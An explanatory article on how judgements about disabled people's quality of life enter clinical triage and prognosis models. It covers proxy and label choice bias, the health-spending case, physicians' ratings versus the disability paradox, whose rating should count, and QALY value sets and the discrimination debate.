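# Disability and quality-of-life assumptions in clinical triage and prognosis models

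## How a judgement about a patient's life becomes a training label

Clinical triage and prognosis models are computer programs that help hospital staff sort patients by urgency, or by priority when there is not enough treatment for all, and forecast a patient's survival or recovery. Doctors and nurses did both long before computers, and their decisions sometimes reflected judgements about the life that treatment would prolong, including the view that life with a disability is worth less, or less worth saving. A model trained on those decisions can learn that view along with the medical knowledge in them.

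In 2024, 71% of non-federal acute-care hospitals in the United States reported having predictive AI built into their electronic records, and about nine in ten of those used it to predict how inpatients would fare. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviews 27 studies of digital triage in emergency departments. Four studies of adult patients gave a pooled area under the curve of 0.874. This means that, given one random patient who went on to deteriorate or need critical care and one who did not, a model would score the first higher about 87% of the time. The review reports no observed results on equity, only projections based on assumptions, and it recommends checking performance within patient subgroups before routine use. Some emergency departments already use these tools. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial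 intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarises an evaluation in which triage nurses with an AI aid identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster.

### Labels and proxy labels

Developers build most of these models with supervised learning. They collect past cases, each with inputs (age, blood pressure, diagnoses) and an answer, called a label, such as whether the patient died within 30 days. The program predicts each label from the inputs, measures its error, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce that error, going through the whole collection many times. It can then predict labels for new patients, whose answers are not yet known. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, notes in its glossary of AI terms that human input to supervised learning comes mainly at the labelling stage, after which the algorithm trains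 independently.

Computer scientists often call the label the "ground truth", and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes it as what models learn to replicate. Nothing in the training procedure checks whether the label is correct. If the labels for one group of patients are consistently wrong in the same direction, a model that fits them more closely also reproduces the error more closely.

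*Selection and Collider Restriction Bias Due to Predictor Availability in Prognostic Models* (Delord, 2026) defines a prognostic score as an estimate of a person's probability of a specific health outcome over a defined period. Developers also have to choose that outcome and period. Often the outcome they care about is not in the data. For example, no hospital database records whether a patient would have recovered with full treatment. Developers then use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one they wanted.

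Proxy labels are a different problem from proxy inputs, though the two are easy to confuse. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) assembled 32 proxy inputs, including a patient's insurance type (a rough indicator of income) and arrival by ambulance (a rough indicator of access to care). A developer can delete a misleading input, but this does not fix a misleading label, because the label defines what counts as a correct answer.

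### The health-spending case

The best-known case of a proxy label going wrong concerns race and healthcare costs, not disability. In the 2010s, American health systems and insurers used commercial software to choose patients for "high-risk care management", programmes that give people with complicated illnesses more attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored roughly 200 million people a year. The buyers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but insurance claims do not record need, so the software predicted each patient's costs for the coming year.

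Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one such algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, along with their bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. The algorithm did not use race as an input. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

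The study then tested calibration, meaning the agreement between predicted and observed values, separately for cost and for health. Write R for the risk score, Y for an outcome, and W and B for White and Black patients. The score is unbiased with respect to Y if

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

or in words, if White and Black patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. With cost as Y, the equation roughly held: at the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and White patients $4,995. With health as Y, it failed. The two results fit together because, for the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical spending a year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to access, distrust and discrimination as likely reasons. Given that gap, an algorithm that predicts spending accurately has to get health wrong.

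To see how much the label alone mattered, they trained three new models in the same way and changed only the quantity to predict. For each model they looked at the patients in the top 3% of predicted risk:

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
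| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have defended any of the three labels, and all three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom row. Doctors had a say in enrolment but corrected little of the original algorithm's bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from those with similar scores.

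The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. As a first fix, it worked with the researchers to create a label that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. This reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

Two years later, *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) defined terms for the problem. The "ideal target" is what an algorithm should predict, the "actual target" is the variable it does predict, and a harmful mismatch between them is "label choice bias". Routine checks miss this bias because they compare predictions with the actual target, which the algorithm may predict very well. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) also describes it as harder to detect than other kinds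 of bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method that could tell the more biased label from the less biased ones with data on only 1,024 patients, though someone still had to supply the candidate labels. By November 2026, warnings about label choice were standard. They appear in *From Data to Wisdom* (2026), in a passage on insurers' forecasts, and in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), on models that analyze heart tracings.

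The spending case applies only partly to disability. Everyone involved agreed that the programme was for people with health needs, and spending turned out to be a bad measure of need. Some labels that touch on disability fail in the same way, but others measure exactly what their designers intended, and people dispute whether that was the right thing to measure. The playbook says that the ideal target "embodies our value system". People who disagree about the value of a life with a disability will therefore disagree about the ideal target too, and comparing a label with that target can't resolve their disagreement.

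There is also much less research on disability. Vogt (2025), in *Disability and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, collected 66 papers on fairness in medical AI and found that only 17 devoted at least a paragraph to disability.

### Disability and an invented patient

Disability covers lasting differences in how people move, sense, think or communicate, and people have long disagreed about how to explain it. On the medical account, disability is an attribute of a person caused by a health condition or an injury. On the social account, it arises when a person's surroundings fail to accommodate them. Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2022), in *Definition drives design*, argue that the account a developer starts from, often without noticing, determines which data a system analyses and what the system is for. Their hypothetical examples include a program based on the medical account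 that monitors body functions for changes, and one based on the social account that looks for barriers in a person's environment and suggests equipment. They regard the medical account as still the usual one in medical practice, so hospital records mostly describe impairments and contain little about ramps, carers or communication aids.

In an invented example, a 45-year-old patient with a long-standing spinal injury has just come into hospital with pneumonia. The patient does not speak and routinely uses a ventilator at home at night. A program trained mostly on records of ventilator use in intensive care may treat the ventilator as a sign of crisis.

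Binkley, Reynolds and Shuman (2025), in *Health AI poses distinct harms and potential benefits*, describe this kind of error. Models often gauge frailty from walking speed, grip strength, rate of speech, the number of past operations or how often someone sees a clinician. Our patient would look frail on several of these on the healthiest day of the year. Here the trouble lies in the inputs and in what the developers assumed about them. A view of the patient's quality of life can also get into the labels, or into text that serves the same purpose, by five routes:

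1. Utility weights: economists give each state of health a number, with full health at 1 and death at 0, and a label that counts quality-adjusted life years (years of life multiplied by these weights) credits the patient with less for each year lived.
2. Allocation rules: a hospital protocol for sharing out scarce ventilators may rank the patient lower because of the injury, and a model that learns to reproduce the protocol's rankings will do the same.
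3. Treatment limits: if doctors hold back intensive care because they think the patient's life is poor, and the patient dies, the record shows a death after pneumonia and the model learns that such patients die.
4. The definition of a good outcome: a study that counts dependence on others as a poor result will list the patient as a failure even if they go home exactly as they were before the pneumonia.
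5. Expert ratings and clinical text: clinicians who score sample cases, or write notes about real ones, may put their opinion of the patient's life into the very material a model learns from.

Judgements built into utility weights, allocation rules and outcome definitions are written down, so a reader can find them with some effort in a table, a protocol or a paper's methods section. Treatment limits and casual remarks in notes are harder to trace. A death after doctors withheld treatment may look like any other death in the data.

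Binkley and colleagues support the idea that these judgements reach training data through both treatment decisions and clinical notes. They write that clinicians' judgements of disabled patients' quality of life, their "worthiness" and the futility of treating them have led to denials of medically indicated treatment, and that models trained on the results may predict higher mortality for disabled patients generally. They accept that some disabilities do raise the risk of death. They also list words found in patients' notes, such as "feeble" and "childlike". They add that the same clinicians may interpret a poor prognosis in light of their own low opinion of the patient's life and conclude that further treatment is futile. That opinion would then affect both the model's training data and the decision based on its prediction. Their short commentary draws on earlier work and reports no measurements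 of its own, so it makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how large the effect is in any working model.

Diagnoses can be influenced in similar ways. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) defines labelling bias to include diagnostic labels that reflect a clinician's judgement, social setting or shortage of resources more than standard criteria. The route through clinical text matters more than it did in 2019, because language models work directly on what clinicians write. A national survey reported in *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review) found that 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI in their record systems in 2024.

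### Survival, length of life and quality of life

Much of the confusion in this field comes from merging the questions of whether a patient will survive, for how long, and how good that life will be.

Whether our patient survives the pneumonia is a question of fact, and the hospital will know the answer within weeks. A spinal injury may lower the odds of survival, and predicting this does not by itself make a model prejudiced. How long the patient will live afterwards is also a question of fact, but a forecast has to rely on averages from people with similar injuries, some of whom had worse care than they needed. The patient might well have both an excellent chance of leaving hospital and a shorter life expectancy than other 45-year-olds.

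Follow-up can establish whether a patient breathes unaided or lives at home, but someone still has to judge how good that life is, and the patient, a doctor and a member of the public may disagree. A developer who wants a label to reflect quality of life must therefore rely on someone's rating.

Ordinary medical language does not separate whether a patient will survive from how they will live. "Poor prognosis" in a note can mean that the patient will probably die this week, or within five years, or that the patient will live and need a ventilator. A model that uses the phrase as its label cannot distinguish these meanings.

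The choice of label can change the order of a queue. Suppose a second 45-year-old arrives with the same pneumonia and the same chance of survival, but no disability. A rule based only on survival to discharge ranks the two patients equally. If the rule counts expected years of life, the patient with the spinal injury may rank lower. If it also includes a quality-of-life rating, the gap may widen by an amount that depends on who did the rating.

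## Why clinicians and disabled people rate the same life differently

Most American doctors believe that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people, but many people with such disabilities say their own lives are good. A model is more likely to learn the doctors' view.

### What doctors believe

For *Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021) surveyed a random sample of 1,400 US physicians in seven specialties, including family medicine, neurology and orthopaedic surgery. They began posting the questionnaire, with $50 in cash, in October 2019. Of the 1,225 eligible physicians, 714 completed it, a weighted response rate of 61.0%.

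In one survey question, doctors rated the overall quality of life of people with significant disability, compared with people without disability, on a five-point scale from "a lot better" to "a lot worse". In total, 82.4% chose "a little worse" or "a lot worse". Only 40.7% felt very confident that they could give disabled patients the same quality of care as other patients, and 56.5% strongly agreed that they welcomed disabled patients into their practice. Personal experience of disability seemed to make little difference to the quality-of-life ratings. Among doctors who had a significant disability or a family member with one, 84.0% chose one of the "worse" answers, compared with 81.7% of the rest.

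The 82.4% figure combines doctors who think disabled people's quality of life is slightly worse on average with those who think it is much worse, and a small difference may be real. *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education* describes disabled people's ratings of their own lives as equal to other people's or only slightly lower. The survey question also covered all kinds of disability together. The sample left out emergency medicine, intensive care and general physicians who work only in hospitals, so it missed many of the doctors who would have to ration ventilators. Later writers sometimes misreport the result. Fiester (2025), in *Surrogate Wars*, presents the 82.4% as a finding about spinal cord injury and attributes two other figures to the survey that do not appear in it.

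Newer research is more mixed. *Attitudes of healthcare professionals towards persons with disabilities* (Radlińska, Radliński et al., 2026) reviewed 27 studies from 2015 to 2025 and found moderately positive attitudes overall, though attitudes towards people with intellectual disabilities were the most problematic. Most of the studies relied on staff's self-reports. A nurse may also like and respect a patient and still think the patient's quality of life is poor. But in one of the reviewed studies, of 248 American nurses, beliefs about the quality of life of adults with intellectual disabilities predicted the nurses' attitudes towards caring for these adults.

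*Impact of physical disability on transplant candidacy* (Marengo, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) found few openly negative opinions among 43 transplant professionals, but 88% held contradictory views about how physical disability affects a patient's suitability for a transplant, and many confused disability with frailty. Only a third of the people contacted replied.

### Whether these beliefs change treatment

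There is much less evidence that such beliefs affect what doctors do. Iezzoni and colleagues asked no questions that would link doctors' opinions to their decisions. A convincing study would follow doctors with different views of disability as they treated similar patients, and researchers have so far done only parts of such a study.

In a Thai survey, *Physicians’ experiences and perceptions about withholding and withdrawal life-sustaining treatment*, 92.8% of physicians who had limited a patient's treatment agreed that expected quality of life influenced such decisions. *Burying our mistakes*, a paper on severe brain injury, lists the physician's expectation of severe disability among the strongest predictors that treatment will be stopped or never started. The review *Going beyond “bad news”* summarises a 1991 study of doctors and their older patients by Uhlmann and Pearlman. Doctors favoured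 life support less for patients whose quality of life they rated lower, but the patients' own ratings were not associated with whether they wanted life support.

In *Predictive accuracy of physicians' estimates of outcome after severe stroke*, Geurts, de Kort and colleagues (2017) followed 60 patients in two Dutch hospitals who were still severely disabled four days after a stroke. Junior neurologists forecast each patient's survival, function and quality of life at six months. A forecast of unsatisfactory quality of life was associated with limits on treatment, such as do-not-resuscitate orders (relative risk 8.8, where 1 would mean no link). But the sickest patients probably received both the bleakest forecasts and the most limits, so the study cannot show that opinions about quality of life caused the limits.

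In *Disability Bias in Patient Prioritization*, Mor, Peled-Raz and colleagues (2026) asked 125 Israeli participants, mostly hospital doctors plus some final-year medical students, to rank eight hypothetical men for ventilators. All eight were 50 and had pneumonia with respiratory failure. They differed only in whether they had a job, had children, and had been paralysed from the waist down since age 22. Participants could rank patients equally, but 61.6% placed a paralysed man below an otherwise identical man at least once, and 38.4% did so in all four pairs.

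Participants with more negative attitudes to disabled people were more likely to give this ranking (odds ratio 2.12). The attitude scale had seven items, including one about disabled people being a burden on their families and one about most of them having a low quality of life, so the study links the ranking to a general attitude rather than to the quality-of-life belief in particular. The researchers recruited through professional contacts, so the percentages may not hold for Israeli doctors in general.

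Two other studies used invented cases and reached different results. *Project Inclusive Genetics*, a study of 335 health workers and trainees, found that participants' implicit biases and personal preferences influenced their advice to imaginary prenatal patients. In *Effects of Medical Students and Family Medicine Trainees/Educators' Attitudes and Knowledge*, Skovira, Sudyk and colleagues (2026) gave 146 students, trainees and teachers a case about a patient with back pain and high blood pressure. Some, chosen at random, read that the patient also had a lower-limb amputation. Preliminary results show little difference in how the two groups would manage the case. Treating back pain doesn't force a choice between patients, which may be why disability mattered less here than in the ventilator experiment.

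Michael Hickson, a 46-year-old American with quadriplegia, blindness and a brain injury, caught Covid-19 in 2020. According to *If Not Now Then When*, his doctors and a temporary guardian decided to withhold life-sustaining treatment, and his wife and the hospital gave competing accounts of why. Stahl (2025), in *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care*, describes a recording Hickson's wife made, in which a doctor explained that he didn't have much "quality of life". She asked if the doctor meant the paralysis and brain injury, and the doctor answered "correct". Nobody knows whether a ventilator would have saved him. The recording shows that a doctor can give this reason openly, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

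### The disability paradox

The gap between outside opinion and self-reports is usually called the disability paradox, after a 1999 paper by Albrecht and Devlieger. *The disability paradox* reports interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent, although the paper argues that most outside observers would consider their daily lives undesirable. For both those who rated their lives as good and those who rated them as poor, quality of life depended on a balance of body, mind and spirit, and on harmonious relationships with other people and their surroundings.

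*Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999), written for the campaign group Not Dead Yet, collects earlier studies that compare disabled people's answers about their lives with other people's. In a 1994 study of people paralysed by a high spinal injury, 86% rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of emergency staff thought they would do so if they had the same injury. Another study found no difference in life satisfaction, frustration or mood between 190 physically disabled people and 195 others. These examples were chosen to support the campaign group's case, so they may not be typical.

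Later studies have found similar results, with exceptions. *Unpacking the notion of “serious” genetic conditions* cites research in which most people with such conditions reported good quality of life. But Radlińska and colleagues cite reviews and meta-analyses in which disabled people reported more loneliness and lower well-being than others. It is therefore safer to conclude that outsiders underestimate quality of life with many disabilities than that disability never lowers well-being.

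The Dutch stroke study suggests that doctors are not always too pessimistic. Of the 26 survivors who could rate their quality of life at six months, 17 rated it satisfactory (at least 60 out of 100), and the doctors had predicted 18. But the doctors were wrong about seven patients. Three of the eight with an unfavourable forecast were satisfied, and four of the 18 with a favourable one were not. The sample is very small and excludes everyone who had died. Still, doctors forecasting for a patient they are treating may predict quality of life more accurately than emergency staff imagining their own paralysis.

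### Five explanations

Adaptation improves people's lives after the initial loss, as they learn new skills, change their routines and find other things they enjoy. Bray, Spencer and Edwards (2020) report in *Preference-based measures of health-related quality of life in congenital mobility impairment* that people disabled from birth tend to be more satisfied with life than people who become disabled later. This fits the idea that adjusting to a loss takes effort, though people disabled from birth may also have formed different expectations.

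Part of the gap between patients' and clinicians' ratings may arise because patients change how they use the rating scale. After a spinal injury, a person might stop comparing their life with the one they had before and start comparing it with their first weeks in hospital. They could then give an 8 out of 10 to days they would once have rated 5. Their rating would differ from a doctor's without either person being wrong about the life, because the two ratings would measure different things.

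Outsiders may also concentrate on the loss. *Unpacking the notion of "serious" genetic conditions* describes the philosopher Ron Amundson's use of the "focusing illusion", in which people judge a whole life by one aspect of it. Someone imagining blindness thinks about not seeing and forgets the friends, meals and work that would continue. Such forecasts are not very stable. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* summarises interviews in which older people judged severe states of health. For four states, including coma and chronic uncontrolled pain, a quarter to a third of those who had called the state worse than death later called it better than death.

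According to the social account of disability, outsiders blame the impairment for problems that come from a person's surroundings, so they underestimate how well someone with good support can live. Bray and colleagues note that people born with mobility impairments do not always see mobility as a major part of their quality of life if they have suitable equipment. In the value sets that economists build from public surveys, however, being unable to walk lowers the score substantially. The social account also helps explain low ratings from disabled people themselves, some of whom may lack equipment, money or company.

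Lowered expectations are a less cheerful explanation. A person may be satisfied because they have given up hoping for things they could have had with better treatment or support. Their contentment is real, but it depends on believing that nothing better is available.

Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|
| Adaptation | In the months after an injury, people's mood, recorded several times a day, recovers along with their overall ratings |
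| Changed use of the scale | Overall ratings recover but recorded mood does not, or disabled people rate written descriptions of other lives higher than nondisabled people do |
| Focus on the loss | Outsiders give higher ratings after thinking through an ordinary day with the disability |
| Social barriers | Among people with the same impairment, ratings rise after they get equipment, money or help |
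| Lowered expectations | Ratings fall after people discover options that they had thought closed to them |

A survey that collects one overall rating from each person can do little to separate these explanations, and several may be true of the same person.

### Whose rating should count

The argument for trusting disabled people's own ratings has four premises:

1. A quality-of-life rating should capture how a life goes for the person living it.
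2. That person has evidence about it that an observer lacks.
3. Observers without the disability often get it wrong, and usually rate the life too low.
4. When a rating affects someone's treatment, doctors should use the best-informed rating available.

If all four hold, a disabled patient's rating should take priority over a doctor's. Binkley, Reynolds and Shuman (2022) reach a similar conclusion about surgery in *From the Eyeball Test to the Algorithm*, arguing that doctors should estimate the likely result of an operation and patients should decide what that result is worth. A surgeon who says that a tumour cannot be removed is making a technical judgement, but one who says that the operation "won't be worth it to you" is making the patient's judgement for them. They warn of the same mistake in software, for example in a model trained on sighted people who regard losing their sight as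 unacceptable.

The first premise is a philosophical claim that some philosophers reject. They hold that abilities such as sight make a life better whether or not the person misses them. The second premise is strong for anyone who has lived with a disability for years. The 1994 comparison supports the third premise, but the Dutch study supports it less because the doctors erred in both directions.

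The fourth premise does not justify moving from a rating of someone's life to a choice of treatment. In Uhlmann and Pearlman's study, patients' ratings of their own lives did not correspond to their wishes about life support. Someone may rate their life 3 out of 10 and still badly want to go on living, so even a perfectly accurate rating cannot replace asking patients what they want. Iezzoni and colleagues also object on moral grounds to using the rating at all. They find it unacceptable that disabled patients should have to prove the quality of their lives to get equal treatment when other patients don't.

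The best-known objection to self-reports is that they may reflect adaptive preferences, meaning wants that people have scaled back to fit what they can get. A person who has spent decades in an institution may say they are content partly because they have stopped imagining a home of their own. If disabled people's satisfaction arises in the same way, their ratings measure resignation rather than quality of life.

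Nondisabled people, like disabled people, adjust their wants to their circumstances, and researchers don't usually discount their ratings for it. An adapted preference isn't always a mistake. A climber who takes up chess after an injury may come to love it, and might not go back to climbing even if they could. A fair test of people's satisfaction is whether they still endorse their lives when they know about the alternatives and have a real chance of choosing them. Some disabled people's satisfaction might fail that test, but that wouldn't make a doctor's lower rating correct. The sensible response would be to offer them better housing or equipment, not to withhold a ventilator because they had been content with too little.

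This reply does not make treatment for disability pointless. A person can rate their life highly and still want to walk again.

### Hard cases

A person who broke their neck last week has hardly any experience of living with paralysis. Their opinion of the years ahead is a forecast, and they may concentrate on the loss just as a doctor would. The second premise then favours people who have long lived with a similar injury. Binkley and colleagues want doctors to draw on both the patient's own assessment and research on people in the same situation. That research can inform the patient, but the patient still has to decide. A rating that a patient gives in the first week may be a poor training label for life two years later.

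A painful, progressive illness may not leave a patient time to adapt, and ramps and equipment do little for pain. Only a minority of the older people in the interviews changed their minds about states worse than death, so most of the bleak judgements did not reverse. In such a case, an outsider's low rating may be right, and the patient's high rating from last year may be out of date. Doctors therefore need to ask again as the illness changes, and to ask about results as well as procedures. *Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients* (2002) asked 226 people with cancer, heart failure or lung disease whether they would want a treatment if they knew the outcome for certain, then varied the odds of a bad outcome.

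Some patients cannot rate their own quality of life. The patient in the earlier example does not speak but may well be able to answer with a communication aid. A patient in a vegetative state, who is awake but shows no sign of awareness, cannot answer at all. In *Physicians' attitudes toward medical and ethical challenges for patients*, 332 Canadian and German physicians judged the same imaginary patient in this condition. Among the Canadians, 46% answered "no quality of life" and 4% said they could not rate it, compared with 14% and 29% of the Germans. A label based on these answers would depend heavily on which country's doctors supplied it.

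If a patient once had clear wishes, those can guide treatment. The philosophers Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers, whom Stahl discusses, would presume that a patient wants to live unless there is good evidence otherwise, including what friends and relatives remember. Some people with profound intellectual disabilities have never been able to express a view about life support, so doctors have to rely on relatives and carers who know what the person enjoys and what distresses them. Clinicians' own ratings deserve particular caution here because Radlińska and colleagues found that attitudes towards people with intellectual disabilities were the most problematic.

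Doctors can also err by overrating a patient's quality of life. In the 1970s, doctors treated Dax Cowart for severe burns even though he was competent and refused treatment. He thought death would be better than the life he would have afterwards, but they believed they had a duty to save him. If a patient's own view should prevail when a doctor rates their life too low, it should also carry weight when a doctor rates it higher than the patient does.

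Stahl warns against confusing criticism of doctors' low ratings with the belief that life must continue in any state. Both views were present in the dispute over Terri Schiavo, an American woman in a vegetative state. Her husband said that she would not have wanted to go on living that way, and her parents fought to continue tube feeding. Twelve disability groups opposed her husband in 2003, fearing that if he won, others would decide which disabled people's lives were worth continuing. A federal appeals court found no disability discrimination, because the decision to stop tube feeding rested on her earlier wishes. Francis and Silvers agree that her own values should have come before her parents'. Hospital data may not show when patients are treated against their wishes. A model that uses survival as its label would count the treatment of Dax Cowart, a burn patient who had asked to be allowed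 to die, as a success.

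## Quality-adjusted life years and the charge of discrimination

Health economists use quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, to compare treatments with different kinds of benefits. A cancer drug may give patients extra months of life, while a migraine drug may spare patients days of pain without changing how long they live. To put both on one scale, economists need a number for how good each state of health is. Critics say these numbers make a disabled person's life count for less. The numbers usually come from surveys of the general public, who, like most doctors, tend to rate life with a disability lower than disabled people do.

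The calculation multiplies time by quality:

QALYs = years of life × utility weight

On a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0, ten years at a weight of 0.6 count as 6 QALYs, the same as six years in full health. If a person's health changes, economists calculate the QALYs for each period and add them up.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments the National Health Service should offer. It divides the extra cost of a new treatment by the extra QALYs it adds. If a drug costs £60,000 more than the existing treatment and adds 2 QALYs, each QALY costs £30,000. This is within NICE's current threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY for new medicines.

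### How a state of health gets its weight

The weights usually start with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, patients rate each area on five levels, from no problems to extreme problems or being unable to do the activity. Their answers form one of 3,125 possible five-digit codes, which, according to ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), run from 11111 for full health to 55555 for the worst state. Patients supply only this description, which is then converted into a weight using a value set built from interviews with members of the public.

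Many of those interviews use the time trade-off. The interviewer asks someone to imagine living for ten years in a certain state of health and then dying, and offers a shorter life in full health instead. The interviewer changes the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two lives equally good. Suppose that happens at six years. Then

10 × weight = 6 × 1

and the weight is 0.6. Someone who would give up only one of the ten years gives the state a weight of 0.9.

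Some people say that they would rather die at once than spend any time in a state. To measure how strongly they feel, the interviewer puts ten years of full health in front of the ten bad years and again offers a shorter life in full health. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, gives the example of a person who finds this twenty-year life only as good as five healthy years:

10 × 1 + 10 × weight = 5 × 1

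Here the weight is −0.5. The lowest possible weight in this version of the task is −1, for a person who would give up all twenty years. The interview's design sets this limit, and some people might go lower if they had more years to give up.

Interviewers use life in a wheelchair as the standard example when teaching people to rate health states. *Valuation of the EQ-5D-3L in Jordan* (Al Rabayah, Roudijk and colleagues, 2024) describes the interview protocol of EuroQol, the foundation behind the EQ-5D questionnaire. Before any practice questions, the interviewer uses the wheelchair example to show how to rate a state as better than death, and then as worse than death. Quality checkers flag an interview if the interviewer skips the worse-than-death explanation or spends less than three minutes on the wheelchair example. In Jordan, interviewers with four flagged interviews among their first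 ten had to retrain.

Answers to the wheelchair example do not go into the value set, but before the real questions, participants hear an interviewer use a wheelchair to illustrate a life worse than death. Cameron, Matthews and colleagues (2024) used the same example in *Health State Utilities Associated With Treatment Burden in Cystic Fibrosis*, and none of their 51 participants rated any state worse than death, so the example evidently doesn't force people to give negative ratings. However, they all had cystic fibrosis and were judging lives much like their own. Neither study compared the wheelchair with a different example, so its effect on the public's answers is unknown.

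### The UK value sets

For the new UK value set, Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults between January and September 2023, 1,102 of them by video call. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* describes the sample as representative by age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic group. Each participant valued ten health states, and together they covered 102. A statistical model then estimated weights for the roughly 3,000 states that nobody had valued. The worst state received a weight of −0.567, close to the −0.594 in the older UK set from the 1990s.

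The two sets differ more for the states between the best and worst. *Switching from EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Alava and Wailoo, 2026) gives the average weight across all states as 0.322 in the new set and 0.137 in the old one. According to OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, problems with anxiety or depression and usual activities now matter relatively more, and problems with mobility and self-care relatively less.

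The older set has a simpler formula, which shows how much can depend on one answer. Its questionnaire had three levels per question, and the levels for mobility were no problems, some problems in walking about, and confined to bed. None of these describes a wheelchair user who goes to work every day. Suppose this person has some problems with self-care and usual activities, but no pain and no anxiety or depression. If they choose "some problems" for mobility, the weight is

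1 − 0.081 − 0.069 − 0.104 − 0.036 = 0.71

The value set subtracts 0.081 for having any problem at all, 0.069 for mobility, 0.104 for self-care and 0.036 for usual activities. If the same person chooses "confined to bed", the weight is

1 − 0.081 − 0.313 − 0.104 − 0.036 − 0.269 = 0.20

The deduction for mobility rises to 0.313, and the formula subtracts a further 0.269 because at least one answer is at the most severe level. Biz and colleagues point out that this extra deduction applies to 211 of the 243 states in the older set. The newer questionnaire has an answer for people who can't walk, which at least lets wheelchair users describe themselves correctly.

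People asked to value their own health give much higher weights than the general public does. Schneider describes a Swedish study in which about 45,000 people used the time trade-off to value the state they were in. The worst state was valued at 0.34. The older UK set put 84 of its 243 states below zero, meaning worse than death, and by Schneider's estimate about 1.5% of adults in England were living in one of them. People in the very worst health are often too ill to take part in a survey, which may push the Swedish weights up. Among the general public, the share of states rated worse than death ranges from 2% in Zimbabwe to 60% in Singapore.

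### The discrimination argument

The case against QALYs runs as follows:

1. A health service that follows cost-effectiveness spends its money where it buys the most QALYs.
2. A year with a disability has a weight below 1, and some disabilities also shorten life.
3. Saving a disabled person's life therefore tends to produce fewer QALYs than saving a nondisabled person's life.
4. So the health service will give disabled people lower priority, even for illnesses that have nothing to do with their disability.
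5. It is unjust to give people lower priority for such treatment because they are disabled.

If all this is right, a health service should not use QALYs to set its priorities.

Nielsen (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination*, illustrates the argument with a choice between two groups of ten patients. One group includes one disabled person and the other includes five. Treatment would give each nondisabled patient 20 more years and each disabled patient 15, at a weight of 0.8:

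- One disabled patient: 9 × 20 + 1 × 15 × 0.8 = 192 QALYs
- Five disabled patients: 5 × 20 + 5 × 15 × 0.8 = 160 QALYs

Cost-effectiveness favours the group with fewer disabled people by 32 QALYs. If every year of life counted in full, the totals would be 195 and 175, so 20 of the 32 come from shorter lives and 12 from the lower weight.

Nielsen argues that a health service has a better case for counting the shorter lives than for applying the lower weight. In one argument for this view, the philosopher Frances Kamm says that someone who can only have a life at a weight of 0.5 may reasonably want it as much as another person wants a life at 1. But the same seems true of time, since a person who can have only five more years may want them as badly as someone else wants twenty. Sceptics also reply that a long life matters only because it gives a person more time to live well, so a health service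 should count both factors or neither. Nielsen rejects that reply, but agrees that earlier attempts to defend the distinction, including Kamm's, do not fully succeed.

### The efficiency reply

Defenders of QALYs deny that lower priority is always unjust. A health service with a fixed budget can't treat everyone, and money spent on a less effective treatment can't be spent on other patients, some of whom are also disabled. They add that the weights only reflect what people want, since most people say they would give up some years of life for better health.

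The point about budgets is hard to dismiss, and Nielsen accepts it as a reason to prefer a cost-effective scheme when other things are equal. The appeal to what people want is weaker, because participants in a time trade-off answer questions about their own lives, not about how a health service should share out treatment. As Schneider points out, a person may say they would rather die than be confined to bed, yet be appalled if that answer stopped someone else from getting treatment. Researchers could instead ask participants to choose between groups of patients, and the answers might be quite different.

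A second defence is that, as Nielsen notes, health agencies usually compare two treatments for the same condition, using average figures, and rarely compare one patient with another. An approved treatment is available to everyone with the condition, so a wheelchair user and a marathon runner with the same cancer would get the same drug. For an agency that works this way, the inference from fewer QALYs to lower priority mostly fails.

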